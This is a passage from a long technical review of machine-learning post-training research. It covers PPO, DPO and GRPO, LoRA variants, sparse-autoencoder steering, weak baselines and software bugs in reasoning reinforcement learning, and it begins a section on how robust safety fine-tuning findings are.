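The tuned PPO then beat DPO on every task tested, but the margins varied widely. On general dialogue, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. A gap that size would appear about one time in five if the two models were equally good. Human judges also preferred PPO, by 45% to 29%. On a safety dataset, 99.5% of PPO's answers were safe, compared with 95.8% of DPO's, and PPO's were also clearly more helpful. The largest difference was on CodeContests, a set of harder programming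 problems, where PPO solved 22.4%, SFT 15.2% and DPO none.

Xu and colleagues corrected a weak PPO baseline, but they may have used a weak DPO baseline themselves. Their DPO model scored zero and produced meaningless fragments of code, which might be what DPO does on data like this or might be the result of bad settings. They chose DPO's batch size by a sweep and tried a few values of β on other tasks, but they fixed the learning rate at 10⁻⁶. In the 2026 sweep of DPO settings by Mahadik and colleagues, the larger models did best on chat tests at less than half that rate.

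Ivison and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for PPO. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 with PPO and DPO on five preference datasets and averaged the scores over six kinds of ability. PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. It was 2.9 points better at programming, 2.3 at safety and 1.3 at reasoning, but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more, with average scores after DPO ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

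Here too, PPO was tuned more than DPO. The team varied PPO's KL penalty, batch size and number of epochs, but for DPO they kept Zephyr's settings, which had worked well in pilot runs. PPO's lead of 0.7 points is small enough that a proper DPO sweep could erase it.

The two studies also disagree about batch size. When Ivison and colleagues generated 512 answers at a time instead of 64, the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. But they still updated the model on 64 answers at a time, so the later updates used answers from a slightly outdated version of the model. Using up to four times as many answers per update raised the score to at most 61.4. Large batches may matter more for programming, where small batches hurt results badly in the other study, than for general chat.

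The belief that DPO was the stronger method did not hold up. The evidence that PPO is stronger is good for programming and weaker for chat. In both cases, it comes from comparisons that tuned PPO harder.

### PPO and long reasoning

PPO fell from favour a second time in 2025, when developers began training models to reason for thousands of tokens before answering. After DeepSeek's success with GRPO, most open-source projects stopped using value networks. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) lists the usual reasons for dropping them as memory savings, simplicity and unreliable value predictions.

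The complaint about unreliable predictions was justified for PPO as people normally ran it. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) found that the model's answers became drastically shorter soon after training started, and its scores fell with them. They traced this to the common practice of starting the value network as a copy of the reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers, so it tends to give unfinished ones low scores that rise as the answer grows. With a value network copied from it, almost every token looks like an improvement. The advantage formula adds up these false improvements over all the tokens still to come, so the earliest tokens get the largest undeserved bonus, and the model learns to write less.

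Their remedy has two parts. Before the main training, they freeze the language model, have it write answers, and train the value network on the rewards those answers actually get. They also use λ = 1 for the value network, so that the final reward reaches every token at full strength, while keeping λ at about 0.95 for the language model's updates. They tested this on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with questions from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

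| Method (8,000-token limit) | AIME score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| PPO with a pretrained value network | 29.4 |
| PPO with both changes | 41.9 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |

With a 16,000-token limit, the repaired PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO scored 38.9. Yuan and colleagues report an improvement from 5.6 to 49.0, but those two scores come from different token limits. The recovery from 5.6 is far too large to be noise. The lead over GRPO is less certain, because AIME 2024 has only 30 questions and the two methods were about level on science and programming tests. The team also reports trying several settings for its own method but none for GRPO.

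Small changes to the repair had large effects. In a separate ablation, pretraining the value network for 50, 100 or 150 steps gave AIME scores of 20.6, 30.1 and 25.1. *VAPO* (2025), a later method for training reasoning models, uses both parts of the repair and also warns that answer lengths collapse under PPO without them.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) got PPO to work without any such repair. It used plain PPO with λ = 1 and no KL penalty on the same base model that DeepSeek had used for a public GRPO result. It scored 48.1 on AIME 2024 against DeepSeek's 47.0 and was about half a point ahead on two other tests, which is best read as a tie. It needed only a tenth of the training steps, but each step used 8,192 answers, so steps are a poor measure of compute here.

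The two teams appear to contradict each other on λ. Hu and colleagues found that λ = 1 was stable and λ = 0.95 was not. Yuan and colleagues found that using λ = 1 for the language model's updates cut the AIME score from about 41 to 29. The difference may come from what each team varied and how it set up training. Hu and colleagues describe a single λ, so lowering it would also have weakened the value network's training signal, the fault Yuan and colleagues had identified. They also started the value network from the base model with a random output layer, which has no learned preference for finished answers. Their very large batches averaged out much of the noise that λ = 1 adds.

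### How two honest tests can disagree

The importance of batch size is the main finding of Wei and colleagues, who compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They measured how closely an update points in the direction that would really raise the reward, using the cosine of the angle between the two. For a batch of B answers, the expected cosine is roughly:

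$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\hat g_B,g)\big]\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Here g is the true direction and ĝ_B is the estimate from the batch. The number c is the agreement between them that an unlimited batch would reach, and ν measures the noise. PPO's value network lowers the noise, but its errors can also lower c, and more data can't fix that.

Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 64 answers in a batch, the expected cosine is 0.50 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. With 4,096 answers, it is 0.79 for PPO and 0.90 for GRPO. The two methods have the same expected cosine at 1,500 answers, so the better choice depends on how large a batch a team can run.

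The experiments mostly followed this pattern. When Wei and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its value network once batches reached about 1,000 answers, but only matched the versions that relied less on that network. On longer tasks, where a model works at a computer's command line for up to 64 turns, PPO stayed ahead until the batch size reached about 2,000, the largest they tested. That part of the study used a single training seed.

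These results may slightly overstate PPO's performance, because the value networks had access to information hidden from the model, such as the correct answer. After counting the extra compute that a value network needs, the team concluded that it is worth using mainly when the training budget is small. So the claim that PPO fails at long reasoning was wrong, and the claim that GRPO is better now applies only to training with large batches and large budgets.

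### LoRA against full fine-tuning

LoRA replaces the full update of a weight matrix W with the product of two much smaller matrices, A and B. A layer's output for an input x becomes:

$$h = Wx+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

Here r is the rank (the number of rows in A and of columns in B), and α is a scaling factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged at first. But A therefore gets no training signal at the first step, and the correction grows slowly. As a result, someone who reuses a learning rate from full fine-tuning will often train LoRA too little.

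*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024), the best-known case against LoRA, found that it fell short of full fine-tuning in programming and mathematics. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reported that LoRA could match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized post-training datasets. This required adding LoRA's small matrices to every layer and using a learning rate about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

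The amount of data is a better explanation for LoRA's weaker results in the 2024 paper than a poorly chosen learning rate. Lee and colleagues even cite that paper as one of those that showed how essential careful learning-rate tuning is for LoRA. Some of its experiments continued training on billions of tokens, and Thinking Machines also found that LoRA falls behind when a dataset is too large for the added matrices to absorb. The two papers are therefore mostly compatible. The verdict against LoRA has narrowed to large datasets, and the 2024 paper also found an advantage, which is that LoRA disturbs a model's existing abilities less.

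The belief that plain LoRA needed replacing has held up less well. According to Lee and colleagues, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning encouraged researchers to propose many variants, with large reported gains. PiSSA's was about 10% on school mathematics. The reported gain on common-sense questions was 37.2% for DoRA, which learns the size and direction of each weight update separately, and a later variant called LoFT reportedly gained another 40% over DoRA. Gains that large suggest that the baseline had failed outright, which is plausible because few of these papers tuned the learning rate.

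The near-tie that Lee and colleagues found on small models after tuning also held on larger ones. On Llama 2 7B, the best scores of LoRA and four variants fell within 0.43 points in mathematics and 1.75 in programming. On Llama 2 13B, the spread in mathematics was 1.81 points. Some of the remaining differences depended on the rank. On a small Gemma model, PiSSA scored up to 1.67 points below LoRA at low ranks and 0.33 points above it at the highest, while DoRA's advantage was largest at low ranks.

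*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* helps explain where the early gains came from. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on GSM8K, compared with 52.8% for plain LoRA. LoRA-GA chooses its starting matrices so that the first gradients are about 100 times larger, which makes up for a learning rate that is too low. That advantage disappears with better settings. On HumanEval, a programming test, only two variants beat plain LoRA, both marginally.

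This leaves the variants with a smaller claim, but it doesn't settle LoRA's contest with full fine-tuning, which these sweeps did not include.

### Steering with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to break a language model's internal state into meaningful parts. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition:

$$a(x)=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

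Here x is the list of numbers representing the model's state at some layer, and a is a much longer list, nearly all zeros, whose entries are called "features". The function σ is nonlinear, and the W and b terms are learned. The second equation rebuilds the original state from the active features. Ideally each feature corresponds to one concept, such as legal language or the Golden Gate Bridge. To steer the model, a researcher picks a feature and adds its column of W_dec to the state as the model generates text, hoping to push the text towards that concept.

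In early 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark for steering. Sparse autoencoders did poorly on it compared with simple baselines, a serious setback for a technique that many people had hoped would give precise control over a model's behaviour.

Arad and colleagues replied that much depends on which features people select. Some features mainly respond to the input, becoming active when the text mentions a concept. Researchers usually find and label features this way, but amplifying these ones may do little to change what the model writes. Other features mainly affect the output. Someone who picks a feature by its label alone may well get one that responds to the concept but can't make the model write about it. On this view, the choice of feature is much like a hyperparameter, and the early tests had set it badly.

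Later studies agree that feature selection matters but disagree on how to do it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) chose features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token, and the average steering score rose on all three models it tested. The relative gain was largest on Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, and lowest on Gemma 2 9B.

*From Input to Output* (2026) tested a new filter on the same 2-billion-parameter model, using 500 concepts from AxBench. The new filter scored 30.5% higher than Arad and colleagues' 2025 filter and 23.2% higher than no filter, which means the 2025 filter scored about 6% lower than no filter. This shows that the 2025 filter's benefit depends on the test conditions. It doesn't refute the general argument about selection, because the result comes from one layer of one model, in a paper promoting a rival filter. The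 new filter's improvement also looks modest in absolute terms, because the unfiltered score was only 0.14 out of 2.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) presents the strongest result for sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, and steering came close to AxBench's LoRA reference. They call their work a partial rebuttal of AxBench.

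Whether this overturns the original verdict depends on what one wanted from sparse autoencoders. Part of their attraction is that they find concepts without labelled examples. If good steering requires supervision to pick the features, a user could put the same effort into training LoRA directly. A defender can answer that the features are still easier to inspect, and Jørgensen and Hansen found that features chosen with only the interpretability-based parts of their procedure had a surprisingly strong causal link to their labels. For now, AxBench's conclusion holds for features picked in the obvious way but was too pessimistic about what the best features can do.

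### The methods nobody goes back to

All three techniques had supporters with a reason to try again. OpenAI had used PPO to train ChatGPT, LoRA needed little compute and was already popular, and sparse autoencoders had a research community. A new method from a small team usually has none of these advantages. If its first results are good, other groups will try it and some will discover if the gains were exaggerated, but if the results are bad, the team moves on and often publishes nothing. Researchers are therefore much more likely to find out that a method was overrated than that it was underrated.

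A study that rehabilitates one method can still leave doubt about others. In their dialogue experiments, Xu and colleagues also tested RRHF and PRO, two alternatives to PPO from 2023 that train on rankings of answers. Both got slightly lower reward scores than the SFT model. The paper lists its settings for PPO and DPO but not for these two, so a reader can't tell whether they are weak or just needed the kind of tuning that PPO got. We may well never find out, since few people have a reason to spend compute on them.

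For the same reason, we can't use these three cases to estimate how often a failed method would have worked better with proper tuning. They are well known because someone went back and found an improvement. An unbiased estimate would require picking abandoned methods at random and sweeping the hyperparameters of each, and perhaps most would be as bad as they looked.

The early verdicts were arguably right in practice, because a method that works only after expert tuning is worse for everyone who isn't an expert. Untuned PPO more than halved the share of introductory programming problems that Code Llama could solve, so a team with one attempt would have done better to skip it. PPO also takes a long time to tune. Ivison and colleagues needed about 10 hours to train a reward model and three days for PPO, compared with nine hours for DPO. On equal hardware, that is enough time for about nine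 DPO runs, which might improve DPO by more than 0.7 points.

The usual reply is that tuning only has to be done once, because others can copy good settings. This is largely true of LoRA, since the main correction is a higher learning rate, which a short sweep will find. It is less true of PPO, whose settings have been less consistent, even among teams that got it to work.

| Setting | Xu and colleagues | Ivison and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
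|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main tasks | Dialogue, programming | General assistance | Competition mathematics | Mathematics, reasoning |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| λ for the language model | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 to 0.99 | 1 |
| KL penalty | 0.1 | 0.05 or 0.0325 | 0 | 0 |

Some of this variation makes sense. A KL penalty protects against exploiting a flawed reward model, for example, and the two reasoning projects had less need for one because they checked answers with fixed rules. But a newcomer still has to work out which recipe fits their task, so the objection is still largely valid. It is strongest against sparse autoencoders, where the user has to find a good feature for every new concept, so the tuning never ends.

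## How many reported gains in reasoning training came from weak baselines?

Critics who re-examined PPO and LoRA found that researchers had underrated both methods. In reasoning training, critics have more often found that methods were overrated, and many of the gains they re-examined in 2025 and 2026 shrank or disappeared once somebody measured or trained the baseline properly. They mostly picked well-known papers, though, so nobody knows what share of all reported gains would also shrink or disappear.

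Reasoning training uses the same algorithms as alignment training, including SFT, PPO and GRPO, and much of the same software. Its results are easier to check because a program can compare a model's final answer with the right one, while a judge usually has to rate helpfulness and harmlessness. Researchers can therefore find out why two teams report very different scores for the same model on the same problems.

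### One model, many scores

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine published models of about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Each model ran 20 times on three sets of mathematics problems, with only the seed for sampling tokens changed between runs. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, scores varied by up to 15 points. The paper calls this a standard deviation, but the standard deviations for that test in its main results table are all 9 points or lower, so 15 is probably closer to the gap between a model's best and worst runs.

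Averaging ten test runs removes most of this noise, and repeating a test takes far less compute than repeating the training. Yet developers of recent reasoning models averaged anywhere from 1 to 64 runs.

Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, also moved scores by up to 15 points. Switching to a different computer cluster moved one model's AIME score by up to 8 points and another's by up to 6. Switching between two evaluation programs lowered one model's score from 22.2 to 17.7 but left another's at 26.6. A team that tests its own model and copies the baseline's score from an earlier paper is therefore comparing two test set-ups as well as two models.

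### Which gains survived a common test?

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested many published models on the same software and hardware, using the best sampling settings for each model. They averaged the scores from ten runs on the small tests and three on the larger ones. The table compares some of the models trained with reinforcement learning with the models they started from. R1-Distill is a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger model, R1.

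| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting model) | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (starting model) | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
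| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |

The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but when Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated its three models, none was significantly better than R1-Distill. Of all the models built on R1-Distill, they considered only DeepScaleR a robust improvement.

That verdict may be slightly too strict, because it rests partly on comparing some of the gains with the spread of single runs, and an average of ten runs varies much less. FastCuRL's 4.7-point lead over DeepScaleR on AIME 2025 is about 2.3 standard errors, counting only sampling randomness. On the other five tests, FastCuRL was either ahead or within a point of DeepScaleR.

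The models that started from Qwen's base models improved more clearly, gaining at least 12 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. However, LIMR gained 10 points on AIME 2024 and Oat-Zero gained 7, but neither gained any on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the older test. Open-Reasoner-Zero, the project that had made plain PPO work for long reasoning, had the most robust gains. It improved on its starting model on all six tests and beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned version on five.

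SFT on reasoning written by larger models also kept its gains under the common test. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, scored 26.0 on AIME 2025, compared with 7.3 for the instruction-tuned Qwen model it started from. This shows that the test could detect large gains where they existed, but it doesn't prove that SFT is the better method, because OpenThinker learned from a much stronger model.

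### Understated starting scores

A baseline can also look weak because the researchers trying to beat it tested it badly. In a 2025 audit, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They compared the score each paper reported for its untrained model with the score in Qwen's official release or in "A Sober Look". Most of the papers reported considerably lower scores. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored worse than the untrained model did when properly tested.

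They suspected mundane causes, such as a poor prompt, a bad temperature setting, a short limit on answer length or a program that failed to find the final answer. Suppose a model solves a problem but doesn't put the result in the box that the marking program looks for. It gets no credit, and reinforcement learning can quickly teach it to use the box. The score then rises even though the model hasn't become better at mathematics.

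The audit suggests that these papers had not established how much their methods helped, but it doesn't prove that the true gains were zero. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not rerun the models. Better test settings might also have raised the trained models' scores, preserving some or all of the gain. Some of Qwen's official scores come from prompts with worked examples, while many of the trained models were tested without them. Prabhu co-wrote both the audit and "A Sober Look", its main yardstick, so the two are not fully independent.

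### Learning from a coin flip

Of the seven papers in the audit, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported the strangest gains, which came from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on progressively worse rewards instead of the usual reward for right answers.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
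| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The reported gains of 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 points from correct rewards start from a score of 49.4 for the untrained model, but "A Sober Look" reports a score of 64.3. If 64.3 is the fair starting point and the trained models' scores stay the same, the gain from random rewards falls to 6.5 points and the gain from correct rewards falls to 14.2.

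The paper's appendix supports much of this criticism. The untrained model scored 49.4 with Qwen's default prompt, 61.6 and 63.2 with prompts from two other projects, and 68.8 with a paragraph of placeholder Latin before each problem. The placeholder text raised the score by 19.4 points over the default prompt without any training, almost as much as random rewards did. Better formatting explains little of this gain, because the share of answers that the marking program could read rose only from 78.9% to 84.1%.

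*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, acknowledges that different prompts make baseline scores hard to compare across papers, but reports that the main results hold across several prompts. In the team's paper, models trained with three of the prompts reached similar final scores. The size of the gain still depends on the prompt, though, because a model that starts 14 points higher and finishes in the same place has gained 14 points less.

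Shao and colleagues also became more sceptical of what the gains meant. In their June 2025 abstract, they suggested that training was bringing out useful reasoning the model had learned earlier. In a February 2026 revision, they kept the 21.4-point figure but added that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Why random rewards have any effect

Random rewards should teach a model nothing on average, because the advantage GRPO gives each answer relative to its group is then unrelated to the answer and averages zero. Increases and decreases in each token's probability therefore cancel out.

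Shao and colleagues argue that the clipping rule upsets this balance. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the answer was written. Clipping limits the effect of moving ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Above the range, an answer with a positive advantage no longer pushes the probability up, but one with a negative advantage still pushes it down. Below the range, only the upward push remains. The average update is then:

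$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla J]=\mu\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbf 1[\rho<1-\epsilon]-\mathbf 1[\rho>1+\epsilon]\big)\nabla\rho\Big]$$

J is the training objective to be maximized, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights, and μ is a positive number that depends on the typical size of the advantages. Each **1**[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The clipping rule affects common and rare tokens differently. With ε at 0.2, clipping pushes a token with a probability of 2% back down as soon as it passes 2.4%, but a token at 85% would have to reach an impossible 102% first. Over many updates, this could strengthen whatever the model already tended to do.

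Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run the code, and those answers were correct much more often than the others. The training raised the share of answers containing code above 90%. The Llama models and the base OLMo 2 model in the experiments never wrote code, and random rewards generally did not help them.

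When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer improved the average score. Some runs still ended with high scores by chance, so a team that ran only one seed could have concluded that clipping didn't matter. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also found that training with random rewards could raise or lower reasoning scores considerably. In a simple choice problem with no language model, they found that GRPO favoured the options that were more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, did not.

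Memorization is a rival explanation. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* reports a circuit inside Qwen2.5 models that retrieves memorized solutions after training with spurious rewards. Shao and colleagues' results are also consistent with memorization. Random rewards raised the AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points, but the gains from spurious rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model.

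Other researchers think the clipping effect is too small to matter and that strong models can improve under almost any reward. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because the experiments used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

### What the model could already do

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, tested whether such surprising results depend on how well a model can already do the task. They measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If c of n sampled answers to a problem are right, the estimate for that problem is:

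$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction in the pass@k formula is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct answer. A model that gets 2 of 16 answers right has an accuracy of 12.5% but a pass@8 of 77%. It can often solve the problem in eight tries but not reliably in one, so training may only have to make a good approach more frequent.

One study trained a Qwen and a Llama model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Both models had high pass@k scores on one set of logic problems, Operation, and low scores on another, SynLogic. Only Qwen had a high pass@k score on MATH-500.

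| Model and test | Untrained | Correct rewards | Random rewards | One training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

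Random rewards and single examples mostly helped where the model already had the ability. Correct rewards with the full dataset helped in every row, including on SynLogic, where both models started near zero. A researcher who tested only Qwen on mathematics could easily have concluded that accurate rewards and large datasets hardly matter.

Wu and colleagues also use Operation to argue against memorization as the cause. Neither model could complete any Operation problem word for word from partial text, yet random rewards improved both models' scores. This is good evidence that random rewards can improve scores without memorization, though memorization could still explain part of the gain on MATH-500.

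Their study may have a weak baseline too. It reports a MATH-500 score of 40.8 for untrained Qwen2.5-7B, while "A Sober Look" reports 64.6. Compared with the higher score, random rewards made the model worse and a single example made almost no difference. Formatting may also explain some of Qwen's improvement on Operation, because rewarding only the correct format raised its score there from 27.2 to 37.2. This objection applies less to Llama's result on Operation, since rather more of its answers were right before training. The pattern also has exceptions, such as Qwen's gain of 8.7 points from random rewards on SynLogic.

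Attempts to repeat the one-example result show that replications can be badly tuned too. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on one example, it scored 54.8 on MATH-500, while the model released by the researchers who introduced the idea scored 71.2. Shao and colleagues had left out a term in the loss that encourages varied answers, and they think this may have made a large difference. If the untrained model's true score is about 65, training on one example improved the released model but made Shao and colleagues' version worse.

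### Two bugs in the standard recipe

The usual way to train a reasoning model is SFT on worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning. In 2025, several teams proposed "mixed-policy" methods that combine the two stages, and reported better results than running them in sequence. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that software bugs had weakened the SFT stage in some of those comparisons.

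The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used library for training large models. When a batch doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, the software splits it into pieces, computes a gradient for each and adds the gradients together before updating the weights. To save more memory, DeepSpeed can run the optimizer on the computer's main processor, which means copying the gradients there. Since September 2024, its code had copied only the first piece's gradient. If a batch of 64 examples was split into eight equal pieces, the update used only eight of the examples.

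The other bug affected how some training libraries, including OpenRLHF, averaged the loss. Let ℓ be the loss on one token, nᵢ the number of answer tokens in piece i and K the number of pieces. The correct average and the one that the software computed are:

$$L_{\text{correct}}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_i n_i},\qquad L_{\text{bug}}=\frac1K\sum_i\frac1{n_i}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$$

Suppose one piece has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1. The correct average is 1.1, but the faulty code gives 1.5, because each token in the short piece counts nine times as much as one in the long piece. Initial training avoids this by packing the text into pieces of equal length, but answers in SFT vary in length, so the error affects almost every step.

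Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three seeds for each version. As a check, they also trained it with verl, a separate library that doesn't use DeepSpeed.

| SFT software | Average score on six tests | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Loss average repaired | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimizer repaired | 53.4 | 0.4 |
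| Both repaired | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 | 0.1 |

The optimizer bug accounts for nearly all of the 5.7-point drop. Fixing the loss averaging added 0.8 points by itself and 0.6 after the optimizer fix, gains too small to distinguish confidently from noise with three seeds. But the repaired software's results closely match verl's, which is strong evidence that it works properly.

More seeds would not have exposed the problem, because the faulty version gave similar scores every time. The DeepSpeed bug weakened only the SFT baselines, because the mixed methods ran in verl. The Prefix-RFT paper then took its SFT baselines from the paper on LUFFY, another mixed method, and inherited the error. Agreement between papers is weaker evidence than it seems if they share a faulty baseline.

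### A baseline with a low learning rate

SRFT, another mixed method, had a weak baseline for a different reason. Its developers trained their SFT model at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate the LUFFY team used, with a batch twice as large and a different schedule. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced those settings, the SFT model averaged 48.3. With the LUFFY settings, it averaged 53.8. They changed all the settings at once, so the learning rate may not explain the whole 5.5-point difference.

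SRFT averaged 55.9 on the same tests, 6.2 points ahead of SFT by its developers' figures. Its lead over the better-trained SFT model is 2.1 points, about a third of the reported gain. The weaker baseline can account for the rest without a bug.

### After the repairs

Limozin and colleagues then added reinforcement learning to the corrected SFT models and compared the results with five mixed methods on six mathematics tests and three tests of science and general knowledge. They retrained LUFFY and ReLIFT and used the developers' published scores for the other methods.

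| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of reinforcement learning | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| SFT, then 500 steps | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| ReLIFT, retrained | 48.8 | 56.2 |
| LUFFY, retrained | 46.3 | 58.0 |

In mathematics, the standard recipe beat the best mixed method by 3.8 points. More compute doesn't explain this lead, because the 50-step version also beat every mixed method while using only a little over half as much compute as LUFFY. Limozin and colleagues used the same SFT settings as the LUFFY and ReLIFT teams, so they hadn't tuned SFT more than their rivals had.

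The evidence against individual methods is less complete. Limozin and colleagues retrained LUFFY and ReLIFT with only one seed each, and their LUFFY model scored 3.8 points below LUFFY's published score of 50.1. The standard recipe also beats the published score, so the ranking doesn't change, but the retrained scores may understate both methods. The ReLIFT team used a library affected by the bugs but hasn't released its exact configuration, and the HPT team gave few details of its SFT training, so it isn't certain that the bugs weakened either baseline.

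SRFT also stayed 2.6 points ahead in the other subjects, so someone who wants a model with broader abilities could still reasonably prefer it. However, SRFT's score comes from its developers' own tests and may not be exactly comparable.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the standard recipe scored 43.7 and the best mixed method scored 21.5. Part of the gap may come from different prompts, since three of the five mixed methods' scores are published figures obtained with a simpler prompt. The training records suggest another cause. LUFFY and ReLIFT started with almost no right answers to reward, while the SFT model was already getting about 60% of the possible reward when reinforcement learning began. As in Wu and colleagues' experiments, a method that looked good on a Qwen model did much worse on a model that couldn't already do the task.

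These results don't prove that mixing the two kinds of training is useless. The mixed methods were meant to replace the two-stage recipe, so their developers had not tried them on top of a properly trained SFT model, where they might still improve results. Limozin and colleagues also tested only two models, both trained on mathematics.

DeepSpeed's maintainers have accepted a fix for the optimizer bug, and Limozin and colleagues have submitted a fix for OpenRLHF's loss average. The optimizer bug is too recent to have affected Zephyr or Tülu 2, but it could have weakened later alignment experiments. It affects any training run that splits its batches and uses the faulty memory-saving option, including runs with TRL, the library behind Zephyr. If a team trained both its baseline and its new method with the bug, the comparison may still be roughly fair. Comparisons where the two methods ran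 on different software most need checking.

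## Do findings about safety training survive a change of settings?

Safety tests have no answer key, so researchers choose a set of prompts, collect a model's answers and decide which ones are harmful. Each of those choices can affect a result as much as the learning rate does. Several well-known findings about safety training have turned out to depend on such details. Changing the settings usually changed the size of an effect without reversing it, but some apparent repairs largely disappeared.

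### Does harmless fine-tuning have to weaken safety?

Developers often take a chat model that already refuses dangerous requests and fine-tune it for their own purposes. Qi and colleagues reported in a 2024 conference paper that this can weaken the refusals even when the new data are harmless. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers, and both models then gave harmful answers more often. Other teams found similar effects, and Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, treated it as established that fine-tuning "inevitably compromises safety".

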